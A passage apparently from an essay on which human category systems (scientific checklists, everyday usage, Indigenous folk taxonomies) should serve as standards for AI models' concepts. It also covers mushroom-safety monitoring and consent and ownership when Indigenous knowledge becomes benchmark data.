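Keeping the disagreement doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it well. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested methods for predicting how different people will rate a text. The predictions were generally better for people who tended to agree with others. They weren't significantly better for people who gave more answers, so collecting more answers from each dissenter may not solve the problem.

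Researchers also have to decide which disagreements to keep. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better study design could remove from disagreement that reflects people's social position, but notes that the boundary between tasks with one right answer and tasks without one is poorly defined. Most datasets record characteristics such as race or gender separately instead of in combination. The differences between taxonomists and park workers suggest that, for trees, occupation may matter more than either.

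Counting everyone equally can still leave out speakers of small languages. If researchers chose 1,000 people at random from the whole world, a language with half a million speakers would have about a 6% chance of being represented. Giving each language the same weight would correct this, but it would give a speaker of a small language far more influence than an English speaker. Choosing either rule requires a judgment about fairness, which researchers can't get from the similarity data.

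### Purpose decides

Taylor's two tests suggest another answer, which is to choose the standard that best serves the job. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt likewise argues that philosophers should study categories together with the human aims behind them, including environmental and ethical ones. Three imagined tools show how much the aim can matter.

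A wildlife survey compares numbers across years and countries, so it needs a scientific checklist, with the edition stated. Otherwise the 2024 merger of the two redpolls could look like the disappearance of a species. An Anindilyakwa speaker who reports a *yukwurrijija* may have seen a kite, an eagle or a falcon, so the survey shouldn't record a particular species without more evidence. It should also keep the local name, because local people sometimes distinguish species that the checklist doesn't, as the Columbia Plateau elders did. A model used for such a survey should match the checklist even where most people would classify an animal differently.

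A translation tool has to match words by what speakers of each language use them for. If a Japanese text mentions a *nezumi*, the tool has to use context to choose between "mouse" and "rat". If a Sinama speaker mentions *kayu*, "tree" may be wrong, since the word is closer to "plant with useful wood". A good test would be to show speakers of both languages the same pictures and compare the words they accept. Checking the tool against a phylogeny or a single shared hierarchy would not reveal these errors.

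A safety monitor for an assistant that advises people who gather wild mushrooms would raise an alarm when the assistant may cause harm. The death cap is deadly and Caesar's mushroom is edible, but both belong to the genus *Amanita*. A benchmark that gives partial credit for biological closeness would treat confusing them as a small mistake, even though that mistake could kill someone. *Bol lu'* works better for this monitor, despite failing Ludwig's test, because it groups unknown mushrooms with the poisonous ones.

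The monitor also has to follow the model's own categories. If the model's "poisonous" feature is active for 19 of 20 poisonous species but not for the death cap, it has a 95% success rate and misses the most important case. For monitoring, the human standard should specify the harm, and the test should report the success rate for the worst species as well as the average.

Choosing a standard by purpose gives priority to nature's categories in a survey and to speakers' usage in translation. This works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which may do several such jobs in a day. It also leaves open who sets the purpose. After seeing a model's scores, a developer could choose the purpose that makes them look best, so researchers should state the purpose before they test the model.

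### New words for a model's concepts

All of these positions assume that some existing category system is good enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject that assumption in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that familiar labels hide the difference. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, so that researchers don't assume it is the same as human sentiment.

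They also add new words to a language model. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a vector for each new word, using examples of preferred responses. They made words for people's ideas of response length and diversity, and one for what a model itself treats as a good response. A person can then use these words in ordinary prompts.

One objection is that longer descriptions in existing words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a language without the word "house" could still describe houses, but it would be cumbersome and couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people.

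Chess provides some evidence that machines can have concepts that people lack but can learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its representations for directions that could explain a planned series of moves. They kept the directions that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn. Then they gave puzzles based on these concepts to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose.

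With only four grandmasters, practice could explain part of the improvement. They also learned from examples, without new words, so the study supports new concepts more directly than new vocabulary. Chess has a clear test of whether an idea is useful, which is whether it helps win games. A new grouping of birds would need another test, such as whether it predicts their behaviour.

Anthropologists who write *sagbot* instead of "weed" are doing something like what Hewitt and colleagues recommend. They use the new word so that readers won't assume they know the category. But a new word doesn't provide a standard for calling a concept human-aligned. A researcher could measure how many examples people need before they can use the concept correctly, but the result would depend on which people were tested. Schut and colleagues chose some of the world's best chess players because they were the most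 likely to understand the model's concepts.

### Turning Indigenous classifications into test data

A fairer set of standards would probably include Indigenous classifications, which raises the question of who may turn them into benchmarks. Ludwig notes in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge* that critics often say projects combining Indigenous and scientific knowledge recognise Indigenous knowledge only where it is useful to Western scientists. A benchmark that uses a community's categories to improve a company's model could easily deserve the same criticism.

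Consent is difficult because the knowledge is shared. In 1998 Brent Berlin, who had studied Tzeltal plant names, helped start a project to look for medicines in plants used by the Maya of highland Chiapas. The researchers sought agreement from individual communities, but organisations of local healers and midwives objected that a few communities couldn't consent for everyone who held the knowledge. The project ended in 2001. People who answered an anthropologist's questions in the 1960s also couldn't have agreed to have their answers used to test AI.

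Ownership is a separate problem. Copyright in a published folk taxonomy usually belongs to the author or publisher, not to the speakers. The CARE principles, which an international network of Indigenous data experts published in 2019, instead call for communities to benefit from data about them and to have authority over its use. Ordinary benchmarks make that authority hard to exercise, because once a test is online, developers can copy and train on it, and nobody can reliably withdraw it. A community could keep the answer key private, run the tests itself and publish only the scores. It could then stop taking part, though outsiders would find the scores harder to check.

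Some people might favour publication as a way to preserve knowledge that younger speakers are losing. A word list can help a community teach its language, but it preserves only part of what speakers know. The entry "*tsa' wakax*: small brown mushroom" leaves out when and where the mushroom grows and how to tell it from others. A brief translation can also replace the original category with a foreign one, as when *kayu* became "tree". Recordings of people identifying, using and disagreeing about plants would preserve more, but the ability to recognise a plant in the forest also depends on people continuing to go there and teach one another.
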